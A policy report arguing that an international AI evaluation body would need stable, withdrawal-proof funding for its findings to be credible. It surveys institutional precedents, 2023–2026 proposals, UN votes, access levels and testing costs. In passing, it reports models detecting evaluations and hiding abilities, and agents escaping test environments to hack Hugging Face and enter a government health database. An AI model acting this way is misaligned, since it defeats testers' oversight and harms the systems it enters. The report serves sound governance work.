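# Why an international AI evaluation body would need stable funding to be credible

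## What an international AI evaluation body is, and the institutions it would copy

An international AI evaluation body would be a public institution, shared by many states, that tests advanced AI systems or assesses the evidence about them and publishes its findings. Its most likely funders are the governments and companies whose systems it would judge. If a funder could cut the budget after an unfavorable finding, outsiders would have reason to doubt the body's favorable findings.

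Credibility here means that people who dislike a finding are still willing to accept that the evaluators reached it honestly and competently. AI companies struggle to earn it when they test their own models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on outside assessors that companies select. That is slightly overstated, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested some models before release. But the companies grant that access at their own discretion and can withdraw it at any time, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

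### Three tasks

Proposals for an evaluation body borrow from three existing institutions, which do quite different jobs.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews evidence but runs no experiments of its own. Scientists nominated by governments read the published research and summarize what it shows. An AI equivalent might read every published study on whether chatbots help amateurs build biological weapons, then report how strong the evidence is. Such reviews can be large and slow. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites an IPCC assessment by 234 scientists from 66 states that drew on 14,000 papers. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) puts the whole process at five to seven years, including a stage at which representatives of 195 governments approve the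 summary line by line. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of the structure, but noted that consensus rules leave it open to influence from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. AI developers would have similar motives to favor low estimates.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear sites to verify that states are not turning civilian material into weapons. An AI inspector might check whether a company has secretly trained a model larger than the rules allow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one proposed method, in which the inspector sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector learns whether the chip is in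 use, but not what it is computing.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, runs research facilities that its member states share. A similar body for AI might own a large computing cluster where researchers from many countries could study, for example, how to tell when a model is hiding an ability from its testers.

Testing a model can be part of either of the last two jobs, since the same experiment may both check a company's claim and advance the science. The needs of the three jobs differ roughly as follows.

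| Task | Staff | Computing power | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing evidence | Scientists who mostly keep their ordinary jobs, and a small secretariat | Very little | Published work, plus whatever companies volunteer |
| Inspecting and verifying | Permanent inspectors and security specialists | Moderate, for monitoring and check tests | Company records and data centres, with a right to enter |
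| Running a shared laboratory | Permanent researchers and engineers | Very large | The models, sometimes including their internals |

Some evaluation work requires more access to a model than other work. Ho and colleagues think evaluators can develop tests and do red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, through an API, the connection software uses to send a model questions and receive answers. Research into how a model works inside requires its architecture and its weights, the numbers that training produces. That research may not require the newest models, which companies guard most closely.

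### Why testing costs more than reviewing

Unlike a reviewer, who reads results that somebody else has paid for, a tester has to produce the results and repeat the tests when the company releases a new model or changes an old one.

Staffing is a large part of what separates a testing body from a scientific panel. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) recommended a scientific panel of volunteer experts. That can work when the job is reading and writing a few times a year, but a testing team probably could not work that way. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for public institutes that pay leading professionals, such as experts in the fields where AI systems now compete, to write and maintain difficult tests. The budget would have to keep funding harder tests as models improve, because a test that every model passes can't show differences between them.

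Tests can also fail because models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated and change their answers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports detection accuracy as high as 80 percent. An evaluator then needs tests that look more like ordinary use, or enough access to examine the model's internals, and both cost more than running a standard set of questions.

Security adds to an evaluator's costs. Someone who works with a model's weights could copy them, so an evaluator that holds weights has to guard them about as well as the company does. Even the richest companies had not solved this problem by 2024, when Belfield wrote that none yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that level, a developer could probably stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee.

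Testing is therefore a poor fit for short grants. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study concerned mainly with Africa, credits the African AI groups Sunbird and Lelapa with high-quality evaluations on project funding. But when a project ends, the capability tends to end with it, and nobody is left to follow a model through its updates. The study recommends multi-year funding, dedicated computing power and renewable access to models. The timing of payments also matters. A review can usually wait a few months for late money, but a testing team that misses payroll may lose people to the companies it tests, and those companies will still release their models on schedule.

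### How a public body gets its money

Public bodies draw on five main kinds of income, often several at once.

An assessed contribution is a sum that a member state owes under a treaty or an agreed scale. These contributions make up most of the UN's regular budget, which funds the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, a panel founded in 1955. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) cites that stable funding as one reason the committee has kept its scientific authority for nearly seventy years. CERN's members also owe an annual sum, which rises with the size of their economies.

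A voluntary contribution is a sum that a state or donor chooses to give and may stop giving. The IPCC and the biodiversity panel IPBES both depend partly on voluntary contributions. IPBES works from a trust fund and has to raise money constantly. Velasco and colleagues warn that donors may influence the priorities of both panels.

Earmarked money is a contribution that the recipient may spend only on a purpose the giver names. A government might pay for tests of cyberattack skills but not for tests of political bias. The body's total income can then look adequate while work that no donor likes goes unfunded.

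Fees and levies come from the industry. A company pays a fee for a service, such as having its model tested, while a levy is charged to a whole group whether or not its members have asked for a service. The term sheet in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a levy on participating AI laboratories and investors, paid into a pooled account with a separate administrator, and calls for two years of funding before the first judgement appears. The proposed body would judge companies' answers about who can halt their work, not test models, but the payment scheme could serve a tester equally well.

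An endowment is money that the body invests, spending only the returns. Once donors have handed it over, they have little left to withhold. The drawback is that the first gift must be large. At a return of 4 percent a year, a body that wants to spend $40 million a year needs $1 billion.

### The proposals from 2023 to 2024

Calls for an intergovernmental panel on AI go back to at least 2018, but most of the detailed proposals came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By 2023, Maas and Villalobos had sorted the literature into seven institutional models, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts. In November 2023 the UK government, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report gave governments a review of the evidence, but there was no permanent institution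 to produce it.

Ho and colleagues had set out four possible institutions that July. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus, like the IPCC. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents include the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, much as Gavi does for vaccines. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers, computing power and models together in one place, following the example of CERN.

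The group was cautious about all four. They thought the commission was worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that it could reach consensus on so little research, and they expected the safety project to have trouble getting access to models. They also called the commission and the safety project an obvious pairing. Together, these reviewers and testers would be close to what people now mean by an international evaluation body. Several members of the group worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose models such a body would have to evaluate.

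In a more specialised plan from the same year, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) could list only six outside organisations publicly known to evaluate large-scale AI risks. They worried that developers who choose their own evaluators will drift toward lenient ones. The consortium would therefore accredit evaluators, assign them to models and fix prices. It might also hide evaluators' identities from developers, so that evaluators would not lose future work for failing a model, though the group admitted that anonymity may not be realistic in such a small field.

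Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not settle how to fund the consortium. Evaluators could charge developers fees and pass part of the income to it. Governments could subsidise it, but they might then force decisions on it by threatening cuts. It could also adopt CERN's funding formula or combine public and private money.

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General convened an advisory body on AI with 39 members from 33 countries. Its final report, published in 2024, recommended a scientific panel, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat and a global fund to help poorer countries use AI, but not an agency. *Governing AI for Humanity* concluded that the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce had not yet been made, and that member states had shown little appetite for an "expensive new organization". Cost was therefore already part of the argument against a stronger body.

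The advisers did leave open the possibility of creating an agency later. They listed jobs it might do, such as investigating incidents and verifying compliance with international obligations. They also named developments that might justify creating it, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain.

### An "IAEA for AI" and its critics

Belfield's paper, dated September 2024, makes the most detailed case for a nuclear-style agency. Its proposed International AI Agency would develop safety standards for the most advanced models, monitor and inspect the companies that train them, and promote research and shared benefits. This last job copies the IAEA, which must spread peaceful nuclear technology as well as police it.

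Belfield expects the agency to grow in five phases:

1. National AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, evaluate a new generation of models.
2. The institutes build a network for sharing data and testing jointly.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at international AI summits.
4. Monitoring begins with easy checks, such as whether companies have published the safety policies they promised.
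5. Inspectors carry out trial audits of data centres.

The IAEA also started small. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the UN's 193 member states now belong to it. States would join the AI version for access to hardware, because under a companion treaty only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. In principle, the import rule could also protect the agency's budget, if members made payment of dues a condition of good standing.

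Belfield answers three criticisms, one of which is that states agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the leading states already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing will provide evidence of how much. This is reasonable but somewhat circular when applied to funding, because someone has to pay for the tests before states reach the agreement that the tests are supposed to produce.

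Another criticism is that software cannot be counted and locked up like uranium. Belfield replies that training requires a lot of physical infrastructure, and that if trends continue, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4 and draw five gigawatts of electricity. Belfield accepts that the scheme would lose much of its point if better AI stopped needing more computing power.

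Belfield argues, against critics who call the IAEA a failure, that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and catching violations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, presents a more mixed record. Several of the works stress the agency's trouble with enforcement. Others point out that private companies lead AI development, that AI changes faster than institutions do, and that chips, unlike uranium, emit no detectable radiation. Controlling chips may also do little once a trained model's weights have leaked.

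Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that it can be useful without being exact. It provides a vocabulary for thinking about rival powers and makes it possible to discuss ambitious ideas. It also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control but failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. Politicians still use the analogy too. In September 2026, a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI regulation akin to that of nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

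Most of the objections have little force when applied only to funding. Whether an agency inspects uranium or software has little to do with whether governments pay their dues late or withhold them to punish it. The financial histories of the IAEA, the IPCC and CERN are therefore better evidence about an AI body than their technical methods are.

Late in 2026 several bodies share the work of evaluating advanced AI, and none of them is an international public institution with its own testers:

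- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence, and it first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is its American counterpart.
- An international network links these and other national AI institutes.
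- METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and RAND are non-government organisations that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits with parts of the work.

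## Arguments for and against one shared public body

The first argument for adding an international tester to these bodies is that two competent teams can test the same model and get very different results, depending on how they phrase the tasks, which tools they give the model and how many attempts they allow. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a practice computer network on each attempt. If an American team allows one attempt, while a Chinese team allows 20 and counts any success, the American team will report 10 percent and the Chinese team about 88 percent. Both figures are correct, but each government could accuse the other of picking the one that suited it.

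There is no standard method for settling the argument. The EU's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk assessment but does not define it, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus among experts on what the state of the art is. A shared body could set the tools and the number of attempts in advance, invite specialists from rival countries to check the setup, and publish one result. Those countries might still reject the result, but they would have fewer excuses for doing so.

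Sharing would also save money. Suppose, for illustration, that thorough tests of one model cost $2 million and that companies release ten important models a year. Twenty countries that each ran all the tests would spend $400 million in total. If they shared one set of tests, they would spend $20 million, or $1 million each. Sharing would also require fewer specialists, which may matter more than the money because few people can do this work. The drawback is that countries that paid nothing can also read the results once the body publishes them, so every state has a reason to let the others pay.

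Most countries have had little say in AI testing. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in November that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Evaluators in London or Washington could easily miss a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Yoruba.

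Finally, companies have had trouble keeping even their own tests under control. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises a brief in which the UN panel described the incident. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. Outside evaluators might not have prevented either incident, but they could have helped the Australian government judge whether OpenAI's account was complete.

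### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), that comes close to asking for such a body. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

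A threshold might be the point at which a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help. Before the institution could call a meeting about a model crossing that threshold, someone would have to test the model, and the other states would have to believe the result. The appeal leaves open whether the institution would have its own testers or rely on national ones, and it does not mention funding.

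The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not those of the United States, China, the United Kingdom or France.

President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave the US position two days later at the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He said that talks between countries about AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. In February, the US had also voted against the UN's scientific panel, which only reviews evidence. Paraguay cast the only other vote against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The US may therefore also oppose a technical body that measures models, even if that body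 has no power over anyone. At home, President Trump preferred an agreement with top executives that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

France tried a different approach. On 9 November, governments, researchers and AI companies meeting in Paris pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked enforcement power.

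The UN and Barbados then held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked member states there to begin discussions on an "AI Risk Management Framework" that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He wanted states to develop it within a year and put independent, credible oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Stubb–Støre appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

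Guterres's request is ambitious for an official who leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to press it. He also asked for oversight without naming an institution to provide it. Most of the money discussed in Bridgetown was for building AI capacity in the Global South. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest in that capacity, and participants proposed shared regional pools of processors. More computing power would help poorer countries run their own tests, but a shared evaluation body would still need its own funding.

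### The committee vote

In the same week, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The yes votes were about 43 percent of the total, counting abstentions. The committee was voting on a narrower question than whether to support international oversight of AI.

РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia had introduced the draft resolution on supporting the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly had created both in an earlier resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The new draft also endorsed the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civilian AI could help development, but it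 would not create a body to test models.

EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports the objections to the draft. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union, represented by Ireland, objected that the text strayed from a previous commitment. It also complained that the draft tried to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before states had properly discussed the issues there. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate processes.

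Norway, Canada and Australia all voted no, two months after their prime ministers had signed the appeal for a new international institution. The result is therefore better evidence that states have little trust in one another's drafts than that they oppose international oversight. That distrust would still make it harder to set up a shared evaluation body, which would need a founding text that most of these states could accept.

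Zambia's abstention had more to do with funding. Its delegation said that developing and least developed countries had no secured resources to take part meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. An evaluation body could have the same problem if poorer members had a vote but couldn't afford to send anyone qualified to question the tests.

### If the United States or China stays out

A body without the US and China would lack the two states whose agreement matters most, and its inspectors would have no right to enter laboratories in either country. In the Security Council, China supported UN discussions and the US opposed them, but letting foreign testers into a Chinese company would be a much larger commitment.

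The best reply is that willing countries could start without them. Evaluators can buy access to released models like any other customer, and they can download open-weight models without asking permission. American and Chinese companies also want to sell in the 20 countries behind the Stubb–Støre appeal. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that market access should depend on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles.

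The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents, so the two rivals can cooperate when the subject is limited enough. A shared method for one test, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer, might be a realistic next step.

A coalition of friendly countries could produce good tests, but the first argument for a shared body, that rivals would accept the same results, would largely not apply to it. It would also have no access to models that American or Chinese companies use internally and never sell abroad.

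### If companies refuse access

Even a state that joins may not be able to give the body access to its companies' models. There are several levels of access, and a company can block each in a different way.

| What the evaluator gets | A question it could answer | How a company could block it |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Does the model help amateurs with dangerous procedures? | Close the evaluator's account or forbid testing in the terms of service |
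| An unreleased model | Is the model safe enough to release? | Hand it over too late for the evaluator to finish |
| The model's internals | Does the model recognise tests and hide its abilities? | Refuse, citing the risk of theft |
| Company records | Is the company using a stronger model in-house? | Refuse, citing trade secrets |

The Stubb–Støre appeal calls for "sufficient access to assess risks" but does not specify who decides what is sufficient. If the company decides, it can offer the public product a week before launch and claim that it cooperated. An access agreement would have to state how long before release the evaluators get the model, which version they get, whether they may test it without its safety filters, and what happens if the company refuses.

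Voluntary promises don't settle that last question, but governments have stronger tools, including laws that forbid the sale of untested models. Asked in Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a laboratory's models in an emergency, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said yes, and that this power should be a condition of the sale. The same contract could include access for evaluators, because a government would find it hard to know when to use the switch without tests.

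Barbados could not enforce such a condition alone, since a large AI company would barely notice losing the country's business. The European Commission, Germany, Canada and the other signatories might manage it together. Without a new law, the body itself could publish a list of the models that companies would not let it test, and buyers could treat a refusal as a warning. This is a weak sanction against a company whose product is in high demand, but it would at least stop an untested model from passing as a safe one.

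### Whether anyone can inspect software

In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, calls verification of AI practically impossible. Kozyulin argues that developers may keep their most advanced work secret, and that the technology has civilian and military uses, spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems.

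Software is also harder to judge once an inspector has found it. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident by breaking it into smaller failures, as the US Reactor Safety Study did on a large scale in 1975. If an accident requires a pump and its backup to fail, and each fails independently once in a thousand uses, the chance that both fail is one in a million. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that this method works only when engineers can list the likely failures in advance. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model, which people use for tasks its developers never planned and which can give wrong answers that look right.

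Kozyulin's argument is strongest against a comprehensive ban, the proposal it was written to address. Inspectors can verify a ban only if they are confident that nobody anywhere is secretly breaking it. An evaluation body could do useful work by testing only known models from known companies. It would miss secret models, as the national institutes already do.

Engineers have also begun adapting the nuclear methods to AI. In one framework that the workshop paper describes, assessors trace the paths from an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and the things it can act on to possible harms. They then report a range of risk along with their assumptions. A range is much less precise than a single figure such as one in a million, but governments could still use it to decide that a model needs another month of testing, and critics would see which assumption to challenge.

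### Speed, shared errors and leaks

An institution that waits for nearly 200 governments to agree will struggle to keep up with companies that release new models every few months. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as the central tension in the UN's work. Including every country gives the process its legitimacy, but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept. The first Global Dialogue began in September 2025, met for two days the following July and ended with an 18-page summary in September 2026. The second, on 3 and 4 May 2027, is the only session scheduled before Guterres's one-year deadline.

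The founders could avoid much of this by keeping governments away from individual findings. Member states would vote on the body's budget, its director and the general subjects of its tests. The evaluators would publish results without the government approval that the climate panel's summaries need. Even within the UN, short reports can come out fairly quickly. Its scientific panel described the July escape of OpenAI's agents about two months after it happened. That is still slow for a test meant to precede a release, so the body would also need permanent staff and early access. Some governments would also dislike paying for findings they could not edit.

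Speed makes mistakes more likely, and a shared body would spread its mistakes widely. If 20 countries rely on one test that misses a dangerous ability, all 20 will be wrong. If each test misses such an ability 10 percent of the time, two teams using fully independent tests would both miss it only 1 percent of the time, while two teams using the same test may do no better than one.

For this reason, a single body should use more than one method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares two ways of estimating risk that rest on different assumptions. In one, analysts write out scenarios, such as the steps of a cyberattack, and estimate how likely and how harmful each would be. In the other, they use a Bayesian network, a map of how causes affect one another, to update their estimates as new evidence arrives. The body could pay separate teams to apply both methods and publish any disagreement.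 National institutes could also repeat the most important tests. This would give up some of the savings from pooling, but an evaluator that nobody checks would have the same weakness as a company that evaluates itself.

Publishing enough detail for others to repeat a test is also dangerous. A detailed report on how testers got a model to explain how to produce a pathogen would show others how to get the same information. Each additional member state adds people who might leak or steal the report. The tests themselves can also be dangerous, as the escape from OpenAI's testing environments showed.

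One answer is to disclose results in tiers, as the workshop paper also recommends. The public might learn that a model had failed a biological test, governments might learn which kind of task it had completed, and only a few cleared specialists would see the full answers. This seems the right approach, but it makes findings less credible, because the people who most distrust a finding may be unable to see the evidence. The body could let experts from rival states read the evidence in a secure room without taking copies. Some secrets would probably still get out, and for the most dangerous tests it may be better to share only the conclusion.

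### Whether existing evaluators are enough

A new institution may be unnecessary. National institutes already test advanced models, private evaluators have skilled staff, and the Paris pledge commits companies and governments to more testing, while a treaty to create a new body could take years. Existing institutes and evaluators may also get better access to models, because a company is more likely to trust its own government, or an evaluator it has worked with, than a committee of foreign states.

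This argument is persuasive for routine testing but weaker when the result matters to several countries. If an American institute clears an American model, officials in Beijing or Brussels may suspect it of protecting a national champion. If it fails a Chinese model, they may see the result as part of a trade war. Private evaluators don't represent a country, but they often need the goodwill of the companies they test. Neither national institutes nor private evaluators are obliged to check whether a model is safe in Barbadian schools or Zambian hospitals.

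A shared body could leave most of the testing to these organisations. It might set common methods, repeat a sample of the tests, settle disputes and run tests for countries that have no institute. Such a body would be cheaper and quicker to set up than a large laboratory, and companies would not have to hand every model to a new organisation. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) allows for this kind of division of labour and acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

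### Which objections money could answer

Money would help most with shared errors, because a well-funded body could hire a second team to repeat its tests. It could also pay for secure rooms and guarded computers, which would reduce leaks but not end them. Permanent staff would speed up testing, but not the votes of member states. A travel and training budget would address Zambia's complaint and cost little compared with computing.

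Stable funding would only partly solve the inspection problem. Researchers could use it to develop better ways to verify what runs on a chip or estimate the risk a model poses. But no budget can guarantee that they will succeed, or that inspectors will find a laboratory that a government has decided to hide.

Funding has the least effect on whether governments and companies consent to evaluation. The US government says it objects to global governance, not cost, so a cheaper body would not meet its objection. If the US stayed out and its share would have been a fifth of the budget, the other members would each have to pay a quarter more to fill the gap. Companies are no easier to persuade with money, because the richest can afford to ignore anything a public evaluator might offer. They would give evaluators access to their models because a law required it or because they would otherwise lose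 customers. An evaluator with ten years of guaranteed funding but no right to see unreleased models would still be testing products the public was already using.

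## How funding affects whether findings are believed

An evaluator with full access to a model can still publish a correct result that nobody acts on, because the people it hurts can point to who paid for it. The argument that stable funding would help has five steps:

1. A finding matters only if the people it hurts accept it.
2. They will accept it only if they think the evaluators are competent and independent.
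3. Competence takes staff, computing power and repeated tests over several years.
4. Independence takes a body that can survive the anger of any one payer.
5. Funding that is short, or that a payer can withdraw, undermines both competence and independence.

Most of the five claims are too strong as stated, but if all of them were true, a body without stable funding could not stay credible for long.

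### Who has to accept a finding

A finding can matter even if the people it hurts never accept it. Suppose testers report that a model helps amateurs grow a dangerous virus. The company may dispute the report for years, but hospitals could stop buying the model and insurers could raise the company's premiums. The body needs the people who would have to act on its findings to accept them. In an international body, some of those people will also dislike the result, since only a country's own regulators, such as those in China or the United States, can restrict a model there.

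Credibility does not require agreement. A government can accept that a test was fair and still decide that the risk is worth taking.

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes credibility from salience and legitimacy. Information is salient if it is relevant to a decision somebody faces, credible if people think it meets scientific and technical standards, and legitimate if people think the process that produced it was unbiased and fair to everyone concerned. The broader definition of credibility used so far in this report covers both technical standards and the absence of bias, and funding can affect both.

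Most people cannot check a technical finding themselves. Cash and colleagues observe that they judge it "by proxy", from the process, the participants and the organisation's record. They tend to discount a result if they believe interests decided it. The source of funding is an easy proxy. A minister who can't tell a good cyberattack test from a bad one can still understand that the company under test paid for it. A new evaluation body would have no record, so its funding would probably get more attention than an established body's.

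The evidence for this framework comes mainly from case studies, including water management in the United States, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. The team's later article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), drew on more than 30 cases, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. Information tended to fail when its audience found it badly lacking in any one of the three qualities. For example, governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions they were not asking. Researchers who already know that an assessment failed may be too quick to conclude that it lacked one of these qualities, and these cases do not isolate the effect of funding.

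Later tests have had mixed results. *Linking knowledge with action when engagement is out of reach* (Emmelhainz, Zarychta and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 261 health workers and administrators in Honduras. Each received a letter about the same strategy for preventing teenage pregnancy. The letter came from either a health ministry official or a representative of the mayor's office, and it used either statistics or a story. On a scale from 0 to 100, having the ministry as the sender raised ratings of legitimacy by 7.8 points and ratings of credibility by 3.6 points, though the credibility difference could have been due to chance. The sender's identity therefore had a clearer effect on readers' views of the motives than on their views of the evidence. However, the experiment did not vary the sender's funding, and the letters did not threaten anyone's business.

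Two further studies suggest that other factors may matter more than trust in the science. According to the University of Vermont, a 2016 study by Stephen Posner, Emily McKenzie and Taylor Ricketts of 15 environmental policy decisions found that contact between researchers and the people concerned predicted the influence of research better than its perceived scientific credibility did. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* draws on more than 70 interviews about urban water policy and concludes that policy-makers care more about whether research is applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible than about its credibility. A well-funded AI evaluator could still fail on any or all of these counts, for instance by publishing a sound report six months after a model has come into wide use.

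Governments can also reject outright the work of competent and independent experts. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008, and their reports criticised industrial agriculture. Velasco and colleagues recount that the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final assessment despite its rigour. The funder's identity also does not determine on its own whether people trust a process. *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough* compares two World Health Organization (WHO) decisions on malaria treatment through interviews with 29 people involved. The Gates Foundation had funded the research behind both decisions, yet the interviewees thought badly of one process and well of the other.

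Competence and independence make an evaluation body's findings more likely to be accepted, but do not guarantee it. Their main use may be to deprive governments of an excuse to reject findings they dislike. A funder with something to gain is an excuse that the public can easily understand.

### What competence costs

Running a test can be very cheap. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of forty tasks for AI agents that handle construction companies' finances, estimates that five attempts at every task would cost $35 to $57 with two of Anthropic's larger models. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) describes a way to cut costs further by trying many agents on a few tasks, then spending more only on the promising ones. On a well-known set of software problems, this method met its target for choosing a good agent at 6.6 percent of the cost of running the full evaluation. If all testing were this cheap,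 a competent body might need little money.

But the $57 covers only the use of the model, not the work of the people who wrote the forty tasks. Other tests also cost more. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, cites an evaluation of six models on robot tasks that took about 99,000 model calls and cost $4,936. Another evaluation, which tested software for small electronic devices, took about 100 hours of work with a person checking results on real circuit boards. Published budgets may also leave out abandoned runs, so the true costs are probably higher.

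Repeating tests costs more, but relying on a single run can give a misleading result. On the construction tasks, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 67 percent of the time on a single attempt, but only 38 percent of the time when it had to do the same job correctly five times. Small differences between systems can be just as unreliable. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* examined seven benchmarks and 35 steps from a cheaper agent to a more expensive and apparently more accurate one. In 27 of those steps, the data were insufficient to show that the more expensive agent was better. A company's lawyers would look for weaknesses like these, and an evaluator who could afford only one run would have no good answer.

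The largest cost is likely to be people. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have had trouble with money, capacity and information, and have faced extremely short deadlines. If a company gives the body ten days with an unreleased model, the body has no time to hire. It needs a team that already works together and has tested the company's earlier models, so it has to pay that team between evaluations too.

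### How a payer gains influence

*Who Can Say No?*, the paper behind the levy proposal described earlier, sets a strict standard of independence, under which evaluators must neither take money from the organisation they scrutinise nor answer to it. An international body would struggle to meet that standard with governments, because the states with the most important AI companies are also among the richest potential members. A more realistic aim is for the body to be able to survive angering any one funder. Governments could still set the overall budget, but no single government could close the body.

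An evaluator that published an honest but damaging report could lose its funding and shut down. Readers might trust that report more than any other, but the evaluator would publish no more reports, and the staff of other evaluators would notice what had happened.

A grant's renewal date gives the funder influence even if the funder never mentions it. Suppose a tester on a three-year grant finds a serious fault in a model from the donor's country five months before the grant ends. The tester has an obvious reason to ask for another round of checks and delay publication until after the renewal date. Competition for funding adds to the pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations article on the UN's AI panel describes UN bodies fighting over mandates and lobbying governments as donor money shrinks. Evaluators competing for the same few donors might promise to be easy to work with.

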